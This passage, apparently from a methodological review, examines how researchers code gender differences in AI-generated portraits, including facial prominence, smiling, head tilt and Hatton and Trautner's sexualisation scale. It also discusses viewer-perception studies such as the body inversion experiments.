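Weinmann and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of facial prominence, smiling and head tilt in generated portraits. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods, then generated 1,344 images with DALL·E 3, Stable Diffusion XL and Midjourney 6.1, models that have all since been superseded. They made half the images in early March 2025 and half about four weeks later, to reduce the risk of measuring a brief fluctuation in the models' output. Every prompt began "color portrait photograph of a".

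The prompts for 576 of the images did not specify gender. Women appeared in 73.4% of the images for "person", 71.4% for "warm person" and 23.4% for "competent person". Stable Diffusion produced no women in its 64 images of a competent person. Adding "competent" to the prompt raised the share of men from 26.6% to 76.6%, making men slightly less than three times as likely. Weinmann and colleagues describe a man as 9.03 times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio.

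The remaining 768 images, half with the prompt "man" and half with "woman", provided the evidence on presentation:

| | DALL·E 3 | Stable Diffusion XL | Midjourney 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger faces for men | Yes | No difference | Yes |
| Faces that smiled | 100% | 97.3% | 0.8% |
| Stronger smiles for women | Yes | Yes | Too few smiles to test |
| More head tilt for women | Yes | Slightly | No clear difference |

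**Facial prominence.** Weinmann and colleagues used face-tracking software to measure the area of the face as a share of the whole image, which is a different measure from Archer's index. Men's faces filled 13% of the image on average and women's 10%, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen man's face would fill more of its image than a randomly chosen woman's about 68% of the time.

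The two measures can diverge. If a photographer moves twice as far from a woman who is visible from the waist up behind a desk, her head and visible body both halve in length in the image, so Archer's index stays at 0.33. But her face covers only a quarter of its previous area. On 30 images that Weinmann and colleagues measured both ways, the two methods correlated at .87, so they shared about three-quarters of their variation. That is good enough for portraits with similar backgrounds. Archer's version is better for scenes with more variable settings, because the area measure gives a lower score when the image shows more of the office or kitchen around the figure.

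Stable Diffusion showed no gender difference in facial prominence. Weinmann and colleagues suggest that it interpreted "portrait" more narrowly, whereas the other two generators also produced pictures showing more of the body. If so, the result reveals little about how Stable Diffusion would frame men and women when the prompt doesn't specify the framing. Researchers testing for face-ism in default outputs should leave words such as "portrait" and "close-up" out of some prompts.

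Weinmann and colleagues had planned to code each face as smiling or not smiling. But everyone in the DALL·E pictures smiled, nearly everyone in the Stable Diffusion pictures did, and only two people in the Midjourney pictures did. With so little variation within each generator, a yes/no code could not detect a gender difference. The portrait prompt is a more likely cause than the code, since people commonly smile for portraits, and *The Digital Mirror* found a large gender gap in workplace pictures using the same distinction.

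Weinmann and colleagues replaced the yes/no code with lip curvature. They drew a triangle between the corners of the mouth and the midpoint between the lips, then averaged the angles at the corners. A wider smile raises the corners relative to the midpoint, which increases the angles. Among the smiling faces from DALL·E and Stable Diffusion, women averaged 16.6 degrees and men 14.0. On a mouth 5 cm wide, the corners would sit about 7.5 mm above the midpoint for the average woman and 6.2 mm for the average man.

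The gap of about a millimetre amounts to roughly 0.8 standard deviations, which is larger than the gap in facial prominence, and it appeared in both generators. However, Weinmann and colleagues chose this measure after seeing that the planned one had failed, so the finding needs a new test. Future studies would do better to record both whether a person smiles and how strongly.

**Head tilt.** Women tilted their heads sideways by 7.7 degrees on average and men by 5.6, a difference of 0.35 standard deviations. Few viewers would notice two extra degrees in a single portrait. But the women's tilts varied more, with a standard deviation of 7.0 degrees against 4.9 for men, so a minority of women may have had strongly tilted heads. Reporting the share of heads tilted beyond a clearly visible angle, such as 15 degrees, would help show whether they did.

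Weinmann and colleagues also discarded and replaced 59 Midjourney images in which the face was missing, covered or turned so far that only one eye showed. That is nearly a fifth of the pictures of men and women Midjourney made for them. Facial measurements require a visible face, but a coder would look for covered and averted faces when coding licensed withdrawal. Counting such images before replacing them would preserve that information.

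### Lowered heads and averted eyes

A head can tilt towards a shoulder, pitch up or down, or turn left or right. Weinmann and colleagues measured tilt towards a shoulder. *Smiling Women Pitching Down* (2023), an earlier study by Luhang Sun and colleagues, measured pitch in 15,300 images of 153 occupations from DALL·E 2, OpenAI's predecessor to DALL·E 3. More women than men smiled and had their heads pitched downwards, particularly in occupations that women dominate. These differences in presentation and the imbalance in who appeared were both more pronounced than in Google Images.

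Sun and colleagues' study is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has replaced the generator several times. It showed that researchers could measure presentation across thousands of generated images, and it gave later studies a hypothesis to test. It also compared the generated images with images already online. Most later audits lack such a comparison, so they can show that a generator poses women differently, but not whether it exaggerates an existing pattern.

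Newer evidence makes lowered heads harder to interpret. When Chakraborty and colleagues named an occupation in the prompt, the men looked down more often than the women because they were looking at their work, while the women were more often idle or posing. In plain portraits with no occupation, the gap disappeared. A man bent over an engine and a woman staring at her folded hands both have lowered heads, but only the woman fits Goffman's idea of withdrawal.

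Codes for gaze have the same problem. Döring and colleagues treated any gaze away from the camera as withdrawing, which is reasonable for selfies. In pictures of people at work, their rule would count a surgeon watching an incision as withdrawn and a surgeon smiling at the camera as engaged. Chakraborty and colleagues avoided this by recording what the person looks at: the task or an object, the camera, another person, something outside the frame, or nothing because the eyes are down or closed. Human coders could use the same options. Chakraborty and colleagues' AI coders agreed well on whether a person looked at the camera (kappa 0.92), but less well on whether the person was performing a task (0.65).

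Coders also need context to interpret hands. Chakraborty and colleagues found that generators gave men the tools of the job, such as a firefighter's hose or a judge's gavel. Goffman's distinction between gripping and caressing is still useful, but it applies only to a hand that touches something. A codebook for generated images should first record whether the hands are visible, then whether they hold or touch anything, and then the type of touch.

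### Gender display and Asian stereotypes

All these codes treat women as one group. *Amplification of conventional female gender displays and reinforcement of Asian stereotypes* (2025), a study in *Visual Communication*, examined how AI-generated images of women posted in a public Facebook group reflected stereotypes of race as well as gender. As the title indicates, it concluded that the images amplified conventional female gender displays and reinforced Asian stereotypes.

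Users chose to post these pictures, so they are not default outputs, but the findings still matter for codebooks. Submissiveness is a familiar stereotype of Asian women, and lowered eyes or a tilted head could express it. If coders record the pose without the figure's apparent ethnicity, a racial stereotype will look like a gender difference. Comparing women only with men would also fail to show whether a generator gives Asian women such poses more often than white women.

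*Imagining the Far East* (2025) asked East Asian users to audit DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion by creating images of attractive East Asian women. The audit identified 18 perceived biases in four patterns, one of which combined sexualisation with feminisation. The task asked for attractiveness, so the images were not default outputs. The audit also had no images of men or other women for comparison, so it can't show how portrayals of these groups differed. Still, the combined category suggests that users saw sexual emphasis and exaggerated femininity in these images as closely connected, even though codebooks can list them separately.

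### Subordination without sexualisation

The evidence supports Goffman's observation that conventional images pose men and women differently, and generators have reproduced several of the differences he described. It gives weaker support to his interpretation of those differences. He called his own generalisations "unsubstantiated", and measuring a camera angle or a tilt in degrees can't establish that a woman looks subordinate. Smiles are especially ambiguous because they can express warmth or just the habit of smiling for a photograph. Weinmann and colleagues cite research that found a larger gender difference in smiling when women knew they were being watched, as they do when sitting for a portrait.

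The cues also do not consistently appear together. In Weinmann and colleagues' study, Midjourney gave women smaller faces but no clear extra tilt, while Stable Diffusion gave them stronger smiles but faces as large as the men's. If a single tendency to depict women as subordinate produced every cue, a generator that was strongly biased on one should usually be biased on the others. Three generators are too few to rule this out, but the results are a good reason to report each cue separately instead of adding them into a "subordination score", which could give two generators the same total for quite different pictures.

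Most of these codes do not measure sexualisation. A woman in lingerie who stands upright with her hands on her hips and looks straight into the camera might display none of Goffman's cues. Only Kang's body display code would distinguish her from a woman in a suit in the same pose, but it would not distinguish her from a swimmer at a pool.

A few cues belong to both concepts. Goffman notes in passing that lying on a bed, sofa or floor also seems to be a conventional sign of sexual availability. Döring and colleagues associate the kissing pout with seduction but add that young people mock it as "duck face", so some of the women pouting may have been joking. A coder can record that a woman is lying down without deciding which meaning applies. The researcher needs other details, such as whether she is asleep, ill or dressed for bed, before counting the pose as sexual.

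In Chakraborty and colleagues' results, the gap in bare shoulders appeared only in plain portraits, while the gaps in head position and activity appeared only when the prompt named an occupation. A researcher who coded only one of these two kinds of cue would have found no bias in one of the two sets of pictures.

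## Scoring revealing clothing, suggestive poses and emphasis on body parts

Advertising researchers began by recording what models wore and whether they touched each other. Soley and Kurzbard (1986) examined both in magazine advertisements from 1964 and 1984. In *Taking it Off*, Soley and Reid (1988) then classified models' dress in 586 advertisements from 1964 and 1,112 from 1984 as demure, suggestive, partly nude or fully nude.

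Researchers kept using such codes for decades. Tom Reichert, Leonard Reid and Courtney Carpenter Childers categorised 3,232 full-page advertisements by clothing and physical contact. The advertisements came from the same six magazines that Soley and Reid had used, including *Time*, *Cosmopolitan* and *Playboy*. According to the University of Georgia's *Magazine trends study finds increase in advertisements using sex*, the share with sexual imagery rose from 15% in 1983 to 27% in 2003.

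Codes for clothing transfer easily to generated images because the coder only has to look at the clothes, but codes for contact between the people pictured don't apply to a portrait of one person.

Codes for revealing clothing also become outdated. Reichert says that bare arms and ankles aroused viewers in the early 1900s as much as partial nudity does now. The comparison is loose, but standards clearly change over time, and they differ between countries where people use the same generator. A specific description such as "sleeveless top" will still be clear after the meaning of "slightly revealing" has changed.

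Krassas, Blauwkamp and Wesselink (2003), in *Master Your Johnson*, added a code for objectification, which applies when a picture hides all or part of a person's face while exposing all or part of the breasts, chest or buttocks. In their sample of 994 photographs from the men's magazines *Maxim* and *Stuff*, 64 pictures of women and 14 of men met this definition. They report these as 15.5% and 3.4% of the pictures containing nudity. Both percentages are based on all 414 pictures in which anyone of either sex was exposed, so they are not separate rates for women and men.

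Their other counts allow a rough correction. At least 352 pictures showed an exposed woman and about 60 showed an exposed man, so the magazines hid the face in 15% to 18% of the pictures of exposed women and about 23% of those of exposed men. Only 14 exposed men had hidden faces, so the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the magazines were more likely to hide an exposed woman's face than an exposed man's. Across all pictures, the code still applied to about 11% of women and 3% of men, because the magazines showed women exposed far more often. The combined code mixes how often bodies were exposed with how often faces were hidden. A codebook for generated images should record the two separately, since a researcher can always combine them afterwards.

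### Hatton and Trautner's 23-point scale

Hatton and Trautner thought the earlier schemes missed too many cues, such as open mouths and suggestive headlines, and judged single attributes when they should have judged the whole image. They scored each *Rolling Stone* cover on 11 variables and added up the points:

| Variable | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0–5 | 1 for a modestly low neckline or bare arms and shoulders; 2 for a bare midriff; 3 for highly revealing or skin-tight clothes; 4 for swimwear or lingerie; 5 for nakedness |
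| Touch | 0–3 | 1 for casual touch, including clasping one's own hands; 2 for provocative touch; 3 for explicitly sexual touch |
| Pose | 0–2 | 1 for sitting, leaning or raising the arms overhead; 2 for lying down or, for women only, sitting with the legs spread wide |
| Mouth | 0–2 | 1 for slightly parted lips without a smile; 2 for a passive, wide-open mouth, a visible tongue or a finger in the mouth |
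| Breasts or chest | 0–2 | 1 for some emphasis; 2 for a major focus of the image |
| Genitals | 0–2 | As above |
| Buttocks | 0–2 | As above |
| Text | 0–2 | 1 for innuendo in the headline about the person; 2 for an explicit reference to sex |
| Body shot | 0–1 | 1 if the picture shows substantially more than the head and shoulders |
| Sex act | 0–1 | 1 for a real or simulated act |
| Sexual role play | 0–1 | 1 for symbols such as a dog collar or leather straps |

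They began with all 1,046 covers from November 1967 to the end of 2009 and excluded 115, including covers with only text, cartoon characters or crowds. If a cover showed a group of men or a group of women, they coded the central figure. On the 75 covers with both sexes, they coded one man and one woman. This produced 1,006 images, 726 of men and 280 of women.

After the coding was finished, the scores clustered into three groups, which became the bands: nonsexualised (0–4 points), sexualised (5–9) and hypersexualised (10 or more). The two authors almost always agreed on an image's band. According to their summary for The Society Pages (2011), 176 images scored 0 and the highest score was 20.

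In the 2000s, 42 of the 69 women (61%) were in the hypersexualised band, compared with 4 of the 164 men (about 2%). In the 1970s, only 6% of women were in that band.

Clothing has the largest range of any variable, but it doesn't determine the total score. The naked members of Blind Melon and the naked Laetitia Casta each get 5 points for clothing, yet the band totals 9 and she totals 15 because of other features, such as her arched back and the hand in her hair. Soley and Reid's four-level scale of dress would have put both covers in the top category without recording these other differences.

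### A generated portrait on the same scale

Suppose someone asks an image generator for "a portrait of a woman" and gets a picture of a woman in a sleeveless top, sitting in a chair and shown from the hips up. Her hands are clasped in her lap, her lips are slightly parted, and she isn't smiling.

Under Hatton and Trautner's rules, she gets 1 point each for bare arms, sitting, clasped hands, parted lips and a picture that shows more than her head and shoulders. That makes 5, so she counts as sexualised.

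Few people would describe the picture that way, and one of Hatton and Trautner's own examples makes the result look odder. A cover of Brad Pitt shows part of his torso (1 point) in a bathrobe (1) that hangs open to reveal some of his chest (1), with his lips very slightly parted (1). He scores 4 and counts as nonsexualised. The *Mona Lisa* would probably also score 4, because she is seated with her hands crossed, has a fairly low neckline and is shown to the waist. With that score, she would count as sexualised if her lips were slightly parted.

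Small changes to the generated portrait show how the threshold behaves:

| Change | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Sexualised |
| She smiles broadly | 4 | Nonsexualised |
| She stands upright | 4 | Nonsexualised |
| The frame ends just below her shoulders | 2 | Nonsexualised |
| She wears a swimsuit | 8 | Sexualised |

A smile moves her into another band, but a swimsuit doesn't.

One could defend the score of 5. Hatton and Trautner argue that cues accumulate, and a generator might assemble a mildly sexualised picture from details that mean little separately. If it gave women bare arms and parted lips in most portraits and gave men sleeves and closed mouths, the scale would detect a real difference in presentation.

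But this supports keeping the five features but not the label. Nothing in the portrait goes beyond the lowest level that earns a point. Three of its five points are for the body shot, the chair and the clasped hands, which are ordinary in a seated portrait of anyone. The bands were based on how scores clustered on one music magazine's covers, where an image with 5 points often had at least one strong cue. A 2008 cover of Britney Spears, for instance, scored 6, including 3 points for a rolled-up T-shirt that bared her stomach. The portrait is mislabelled because of the threshold and a pose rule that treats all sitting as suggestive.

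A partial fix would be to call an image sexualised only if it has at least one stronger cue, which could be a sex act, sexual role play or a score of 2 or more on any variable. Spears and Blind Melon would stay in the sexualised band, but the seated woman would not. Researchers would still have to test the rule on new images, because it is easy to write a rule that fits the examples that inspired it.

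The mouth variable could also distort comparisons between generators. Broad smiles score 0, so if one generator makes nearly everyone smile and another hardly anyone, far more of the second generator's figures could score a point for parted lips. A researcher comparing the two generators' totals could mistake a difference in smiling for a difference in sexualisation. Goffman's scheme would bias the comparison in the opposite direction, because it treats a broad smile as a sign of subordination.

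### Scores without a cover line

A generated portrait usually has no headline, which removes 2 points from the scale and lowers the maximum to 21.

The prompt is not a good substitute, because viewers of the finished picture normally don't see it, and scoring it would mix what the user asked for with what the generator added. Coders can score words that appear inside the picture, as on a generated film poster, and captions in studies of images posted online, because viewers see both.

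Shrinking the bands in proportion makes little difference, since the lower threshold would fall only from 5 to 4.6 and the upper from 10 to 9.1. Removing the text does not change the band of any cover that Hatton and Trautner describe in detail. The score for Adam Lambert's cover falls from 13 to 12 and for Christina Aguilera's from 20 to 18. A cover of two *Gossip Girl* actresses licking an ice cream drops from 12 to 10 and only just stays hypersexualised. But Hatton and Trautner chose these covers to illustrate their categories, and some of the other covers near a threshold would probably change band.

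A sounder method would be to rescore the magazine covers without their text and see where the new totals cluster. Comparisons between covers and generated portraits should leave out the text points for both, because otherwise covers can score up to 2 points higher on their text alone.

The upper band has a bigger problem, which is that ordinary outputs will struggle to reach it. Points for genitals, sex acts and role play will be rare in default outputs, especially after safety filtering, so only 17 points are likely to be available. A woman in lingerie who lies on a bed with her lips parted scores 8, with 4 for clothing, 2 for pose, 1 for her mouth and 1 for the body shot. If a generator returned that picture for "an accountant", most people would find it extreme, yet it would need another 2 points to count as hypersexualised.

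Almost every default output would therefore fall in the lower two bands, and many differences between women and men would fall within the "nonsexualised" band. A researcher could set new thresholds from the generated images, but "hypersexualised" would then mean "extreme for this generator", and the results would no longer be comparable with those for *Rolling Stone*. Publishing the full distribution of scores is better because readers can then apply their own thresholds.

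### What the sum assumes

Every point on the scale has the same weight. Sitting in a chair adds as much to the total as simulating a sex act. Clasping one's hands adds 1 point, the same as being naked instead of wearing a swimsuit.

Hatton and Trautner allowed some variables to add more points than others, with up to 5 for clothing but only 2 for the mouth. These ranges are sensible guesses about importance, and other researchers could reasonably guess differently. *What is sexy?*, a Texas Tech University thesis on magazine advertisements, criticised past studies for relying on intuitive definitions and said that researchers did not know what makes an advertisement sexy. Researchers could instead estimate the weights from viewers' ratings.

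The variables also overlap. Nakedness adds 5 points and makes it easier for an image to emphasise breasts, genitals and buttocks, which can add 6 more. On Aguilera's cover, nakedness and these three body parts account for 10 of the 20 points. Framing has a similar effect. A body shot adds only 1 point itself, but an image without one can't get most of the points for touch, pose, genitals and buttocks.

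Adding up the points also assumes that each cue means the same thing in every context. A naked patient on an operating table gets 5 for nakedness, 2 for lying down and 1 for the body shot, a total of 8, which is more than Spears scores. This result is hard to reconcile with Hatton and Trautner's argument that a *combination* of cues leaves viewers little room for other readings. If nudity means something different on a bed than in an operating theatre, a scale should be able to score it differently in the two places, which a simple sum can't do.

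Very different pictures can therefore get the same total. The seated woman in the sleeveless top scores 5, and so does a competitive swimmer standing beside a pool, with 4 points for her swimsuit and 1 for the body shot. A woman standing in her underwear in an accountant's office would also score 5.

Equal weights do make the arithmetic easy to check, and they prevent a researcher from adjusting the weights afterwards to produce a more striking result. They probably did little harm on *Rolling Stone* covers, where the top scorers had so many strong cues that almost any reasonable weighting would have put them near the top. Default outputs will mostly have a few weak cues, so their ranking depends much more on the weights. A researcher who wants a total should recalculate it with several plausible sets of weights and check whether the gap between women and men remains.

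### Body parts and faceless crops

Coding emphasis on a body part takes more judgement than coding clothes. Hatton and Trautner give 1 point if, for example, a woman's breasts are a centrepiece of the image but clothing mostly covers them. They give 2 points if a body part is a major focus, as when a model's trousers are unbuttoned and pulled down. Coders must decide for themselves when a visible chest becomes a centrepiece.

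Researchers who study exercise pictures on social media use more concrete signs of emphasis on body parts. *A Longitudinal and Comparative Content Analysis of Instagram Fitness Posts* looked for cropping and closeness to the camera, and listed the parts that could be emphasised: buttocks, abdomen, arms, chest and legs. It separately recorded whether the face was visible and roughly how much of the body was shown (25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). A reader can therefore tell whether a picture emphasises the chest through a close crop or through a low-cut top in a full-length shot.

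*“Fitspiration” on Social Media* used 28 variables, including emphasis on the stomach or buttocks. When a picture showed several people of the same gender, coders chose the main subject or, if there was no obvious one, the person on the left. The rule is arbitrary, but it stops coders from picking whichever person looks most sexualised, and it would work equally well for generated images of groups.

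On the 23-point scale, cropping out someone's head can lower the score. A picture of a woman in a skin-tight top that makes her breasts the main focus gets 3 points for clothing, 2 for breasts and 1 for the body shot. If it shows her face with parted lips, it gets another point for the mouth and scores 7. If the frame cuts her off at the neck, it scores 6. Krassas and colleagues would regard the cropped picture as more objectifying, provided that her top exposed some of her breasts. The rules of *SafeVision* (2025), an automated system for moderating images, also treat such crops as a problem and class a picture taken from the breast without the face as "Sexy", whatever the person's posture.

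Faceless crops are probably uncommon when the prompt is simply "a woman", and more likely when it names a garment or jewellery. Differences in framing that leave the face visible matter more. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023), an early study of the image generator Stable Diffusion, found that its pictures of American and European women were mostly headshots, while its pictures of Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women showed and accentuated the breasts and hips. Developers have since replaced the model, but the example is useful because framing and emphasis changed together. On Hatton and Trautner's scale, the wider frame would add a point to the second group even if the pictures did not accentuate those body parts.

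Men's magazines had a similar imbalance. In Krassas and colleagues' sample, 16.4% of the pictures of men were headshots, against 6.9% of those of women. A body shot adds a point, so a group that appears in body shots more often will have a higher average score, other things being equal. Hatton and Trautner's rules make this worse by giving a body part 0 both when it is out of the frame and when it is visible but not emphasised. This is defensible for a magazine cover, because an editor chose the crop as part of the message. In a generated picture, the crop may come from a word such as "portrait" in the prompt. The "not visible" value that posture codes need would help here too, and researchers should compare groups separately within body shots and within headshots.

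### Distorted bodies and painted styles

The older codebooks were written for camera images of real bodies, but generators sometimes produce an extra hand, a leg that bends the wrong way or a strap that turns into skin. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but a large sample will still contain some.

Such mistakes can add points on a sexualisation scale. A stray third hand on a woman's chest could count as provocative touch. Krassas and colleagues had a category for people "contorting" their bodies, which they linked to sexual availability. An impossible twist of the spine would fit that category even though it is an image error rather than a pose. If the edge of a top blends into the shoulder, coders can't tell whether the shoulder is bare.

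One option is to code whatever an ordinary viewer would notice at normal size and flag any distortion of the body in a separate variable. The researcher can then run the analysis with and without the flagged images. Discarding them all at the start is riskier. If a generator distorts reclining figures more often than standing ones, this would also remove suggestive poses from the sample.

Generated bodies can also be coherent but exaggerated. An image generator can emphasise a woman's breasts with clothes, pose, lighting and framing, as a photographer can, but it can also make them larger, or narrow her waist beyond what any real body would allow. None of Hatton and Trautner's 11 variables records body shape, so a woman with an impossible figure in a loose jumper could score very low. A codebook for generated images needs a variable for exaggerated proportions, with example pictures to show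 coders where exaggeration begins.

Paintings and drawings raise the same question, since exaggeration is normal in some styles. Hatton and Trautner excluded cartoon characters and Krassas and colleagues excluded drawings, so neither study offers guidance. *SafeVision* applies several of its rules for photographs to cartoons and animation, including rules about nudity without visible genitals. Using the same rules works reasonably well for clothes and poses, which are still recognisable when drawn. It works less well for faces, because a mouth may be drawn as two short lines that don't show whether the lips are parted.

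Style can also affect comparisons between groups. If a generator tends to show women in painted images and men in photographic ones, coders will have trouble scoring the two sets by the same standard. The codebook should require coders to record the style of each image and allow them to answer "cannot tell" for details the style leaves out. Researchers should report results for photographic and painted images separately.

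### A total, a single label or separate features

Instead of calculating a total, researchers could ask one yes/no question: is this person sexualised? Coders can work quickly, and the resulting percentage is easy to understand, but a single label hides differences between images. *SafeVision*'s "Sexy" class, for example, includes a kiss between two clothed people, a thong and a close-up of someone's buttocks. That may suit a moderation system, which only has to decide what to do with an image, but a researcher would want to know which of these a generator was producing.

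A single label also misses changes in intensity, as Hatton and Trautner's results show. If every image scoring 5 or more is coded as sexualised, the share of sexualised women roughly doubled between the 1970s and the 2000s, from 42% to 83%, while the share of men rose from about 13% to 17%. The share in the upper band, which this single cut-off doesn't separate out, grew about tenfold among women but hardly changed among men.

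Heldman (2012), a political scientist, replaces the single question with seven yes/no questions about sexual objectification. Each covers a particular kind of image, such as one that shows a person as something for sale. The answers give more detail than a single label would, but the wording of a question can assume a judgement. One question asks whether an image treats "a sexualized person's body as a canvas", so the coder must first decide whether the person is sexualised.

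Members of the public can also make the single judgement. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), participants rated how "NSFW" (unsuitable for work) generated images were, and gave significantly lower ratings to images of women generated from neutral prompts. Such ratings reflect an overall impression, which no list of features fully captures, but they don't show whether the low scores were due to clothing, pose or framing.

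The third option is to report every feature separately. A University of Toronto study prompted DALL·E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion for female and male bodies, including athletes. *How AI's distorted body ideals could contribute to body dysmorphia*, the researchers' own account on PsyPost, reports that 87.5% of the images of females showed revealing clothing and the same share showed thin bodies. All the athletes wore revealing exercise gear. Separate figures allow two corrections that a single sexualisation score would not. A reader can discount the figure for athletes, who often wear little, and keep the rest. A reader can also allow for the prompts, which asked for bodies and so made the images more likely to show them.

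Separate figures still don't show how the features combine. If 20% of women in a sample have bare shoulders and 20% are lying down, these could be the same women, which would suggest a recognisable sexualised type, or two separate groups. Researchers should also report which features appear together, and how often. Those figures would capture Hatton and Trautner's idea of accumulation better than their own total does, because they identify the features that accumulate.

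Testing many features also raises the risk of false positives. If a generator portrays women and men alike, a researcher who compares them on 11 independent features, using the usual 5% threshold each time, still has a 43% chance of finding at least one false difference. Researchers can limit this risk by choosing two or three main features before generating any images and treating unexpected differences in the others as hypotheses for the next study.

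## Whether coded features match what viewers perceive

Hatton and Trautner argued that a picture with many sexual cues makes it hard for viewers to see its subject as a person, but they didn't ask any viewers. Researchers who do ask viewers have to distinguish between a feature of the picture, a rating of it and a change in how viewers perceive the person shown. In a portrait of a woman, a coder can record that her shoulders are bare. Viewers can rate how sexualised she looks, for instance on a scale from 1 to 7. They may also come to see the woman herself as less intelligent, less able to plan or less sensitive to pain.

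A coded feature can predict how sexualised viewers rate a person in an image without predicting whether they objectify that person. If bare shoulders make a woman look more sexualised but don't change what viewers think of her mind, they are a reasonable sign of sexualisation but poor evidence that viewers objectify her.

### What viewers think of the person

Kellie, Blake and Brooks (2019), in *What drives female objectification?*, used 56 full-length photographs of women in clothes ranging from bikinis to blazers. One group of 279 people rated how attractive each woman was, how old she looked and how open to casual sex she seemed. A separate group of 1,695 people judged each woman's mental capacities and moral status, so no one's rating of a woman's openness to casual sex could directly influence their own rating of her mind.

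Viewers credited women with less mind and moral status if another group had rated them as open to casual sex, and with more if that group had rated them as attractive. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.70, so their opposite associations with perceived mind partly cancel out. If those associations were equally strong, attractiveness would offset 70% of the penalty for seeming open to casual sex. A sexualisation score that rises with both ratings could therefore show almost no relationship with perceived mind, even though both ratings are related to it. Researchers who test a codebook against viewers' judgements should also collect attractiveness ratings.

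Kellie and colleagues cite research showing that people often take revealing clothes as a sign of promiscuity, though the sign is inaccurate. If viewers attribute less mind to a woman because of that inference, the same amount of skin should matter less when they have another explanation for it, such as a swimming race.

The photographs differed in many ways, so experiments are better evidence of cause. Arnocky et al. (2019) found that a sexualised appearance lowered ratings of a woman's humanness. Follow-up studies indicated that the effect did not arise because her clothes were unusual for a university. A code for whether clothes fit the setting may therefore not predict how human the person seems.

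Arnocky et al. also linked lower humanness ratings to more aggression towards the woman, but only among women who were relatively competitive with other women. This finding is about how some people treat a sexualised woman and doesn't show that sexualised pictures harm the people who look at them.

A feature that isn't obviously sexual can also lower perceived humanness. PsyPost's *Exposing baby bumps lowers perceptions of women's humanness, study finds* describes an experiment in which 258 people saw a pregnant woman with her belly either exposed or covered. Another experiment, with 417 people, added pictures of her not pregnant. Hatton and Trautner's scale scores a bare midriff the same whether or not the woman is pregnant.

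### Recognising bodies upside down

Ratings are only useful if people know their own reactions and report them honestly. Some psychologists have therefore looked for signs of objectification in how well people recognise pictures. Bodies and faces are harder to recognise upside down, and this inversion effect is usually weaker for objects. The common explanation is that people perceive a body as an arrangement of parts, which is hard to recognise upside down, but identify many objects part by part.

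Bernard, Gervais and colleagues (2012), in *Integrating Sexual Objectification With Object Versus Person Recognition*, applied this idea to sexualised pictures. They showed 78 students 48 photographs of men and women in swimwear or underwear, with half of the photographs upside down. Each photograph appeared for a quarter of a second. After a one-second blank, the student saw it beside its mirror image and had to pick the original.

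Students recognised 85% of the men shown upright and 73% of those shown upside down. Turning the pictures of women upside down made no significant difference, and students still recognised 83% of them. Bernard and colleagues concluded that, at a basic cognitive level, people perceive sexualised men as persons and sexualised women as objects.

The mirror images are a weakness of the design. A woman leaning on one hip with a hand raised is easier to tell from her mirror image than a man standing straight with his arms at his sides. *The Sexualized-Body-Inversion Hypothesis Revisited* (Schmidt and Kistemaker, 2015) measured the angles of lines through the eyes, shoulders, elbows, hands and hips in the original photographs, and found that the women's poses were more asymmetric, especially at the hands and hips.

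The original experiment also used different photographs for the upright and upside-down conditions. The women shown upside down tended to be the most asymmetric, though with only 12 pictures in each condition this could be chance.

Schmidt and Kistemaker then showed 60 adults every photograph both upright and upside down. When they analysed only the original arrangement, they got the original result. In the opposite arrangement, the result reversed, and turning the pictures upside down made women harder to recognise but not men. Across all the photographs, the inversion effect did not differ between men and women. It also did not differ in a new set of nude photographs with matched asymmetry, whether or not the bodies were covered from thigh to chest.

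Bernard, Gervais and colleagues (2015) responded with a commentary that mentions an exact replication of their experiment. But an exact replication repeats any flaw in the choice of pictures. Schmidt (2015) restated the case for asymmetry in *Response*.

But asymmetry doesn't fully explain why the inversion effect is smaller for women. In *Measuring objectification through the Body Inversion Paradigm*, Zogmaister, Durante and colleagues (2020) showed 101 people the original photographs upright and upside down. They found a smaller effect for women even after adjusting for asymmetry, though the difference was only just statistically significant. They then ran two more studies, each with 100 people, using new photographs of 12 men and 12 women. The models wore underwear or swimwear in one study and were fully dressed in the other.

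Zogmaister and colleagues also scored every photograph on Hatton and Trautner's scale, so their studies directly test whether high scores go with a change in perception:

| Photographs | Average score, men | Average score, women | Drop in accuracy upside down, men | Drop in accuracy upside down, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set, in swimwear or underwear | 8.5 | 8.8 | 7 points | 3 points |
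| New models, in swimwear or underwear | 7.8 | 6.7 | 7 points | 9 points |
| New models, fully dressed | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3 points | 7 points |

With the new models, the inversion effects for men and women did not differ significantly. The sexualisation scores didn't predict the inversion effect in any of the three studies. If a small drop in accuracy meant objectification, viewers would have objectified the fully dressed men as much as the original women in underwear.

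The recognition task looks more doubtful than the scale, though either could be at fault. In *Understanding the mechanisms behind the sexualized-body inversion hypothesis*, Cogoni and colleagues (2018) found that when pictures were not matched for asymmetry, people recognised sexualised women about equally well upright and upside down, as they did houses. But Zogmaister and colleagues point out that the same research found as strong an inversion effect for undressed female mannequins as for fully dressed women. The task treats an inversion effect as a sign that people perceive a figure as a person, so this finding would mean that they perceive shop mannequins as persons. Zogmaister and colleagues add that sexualisation was related to objectification in research that used other measures, so their own result is weak evidence against the scale.

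The best defence of the task comes from experiments that keep the pictures constant and vary another factor. Zogmaister and colleagues describe one in which photographs of sexualised women produced an inversion effect only when participants had received humanising information about the women. Civile and Obhi (2016), in *Power, Objectification, and Recognition of Sexualized Women and Men*, found an inversion effect for sexualised men among women primed to feel less powerful, but not among women primed to feel powerful.

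Differences between pictures can't easily explain these results. If the results hold up, they limit what any codebook can do, because two viewers could perceive the same picture differently depending on what they know and how they feel.

### Clothing against posture

Models in underwear often also pose suggestively, so the dehumanising effect of sexualised pictures may come from posture rather than revealing clothes. According to Bernard and Wollast (2019) in *Why Is Sexualization Dehumanizing?*, most scholars have attributed the effect to the clothes.

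Bernard et al. (2019) separated the effects of clothing and posture by photographing the same people in covering and revealing clothes, and in neutral and suggestive poses. They first asked 43 people to rate how sexualised one man and one woman looked in these pictures, from 1 to 7. A suggestive pose raised the average rating from 1.8 to 4.7, while revealing clothes raised it from 2.7 to 3.8, so posture had more than twice the effect of clothing. The true gap may be smaller, because each rater saw both poses but only one level of clothing, which probably made the change of pose more noticeable.

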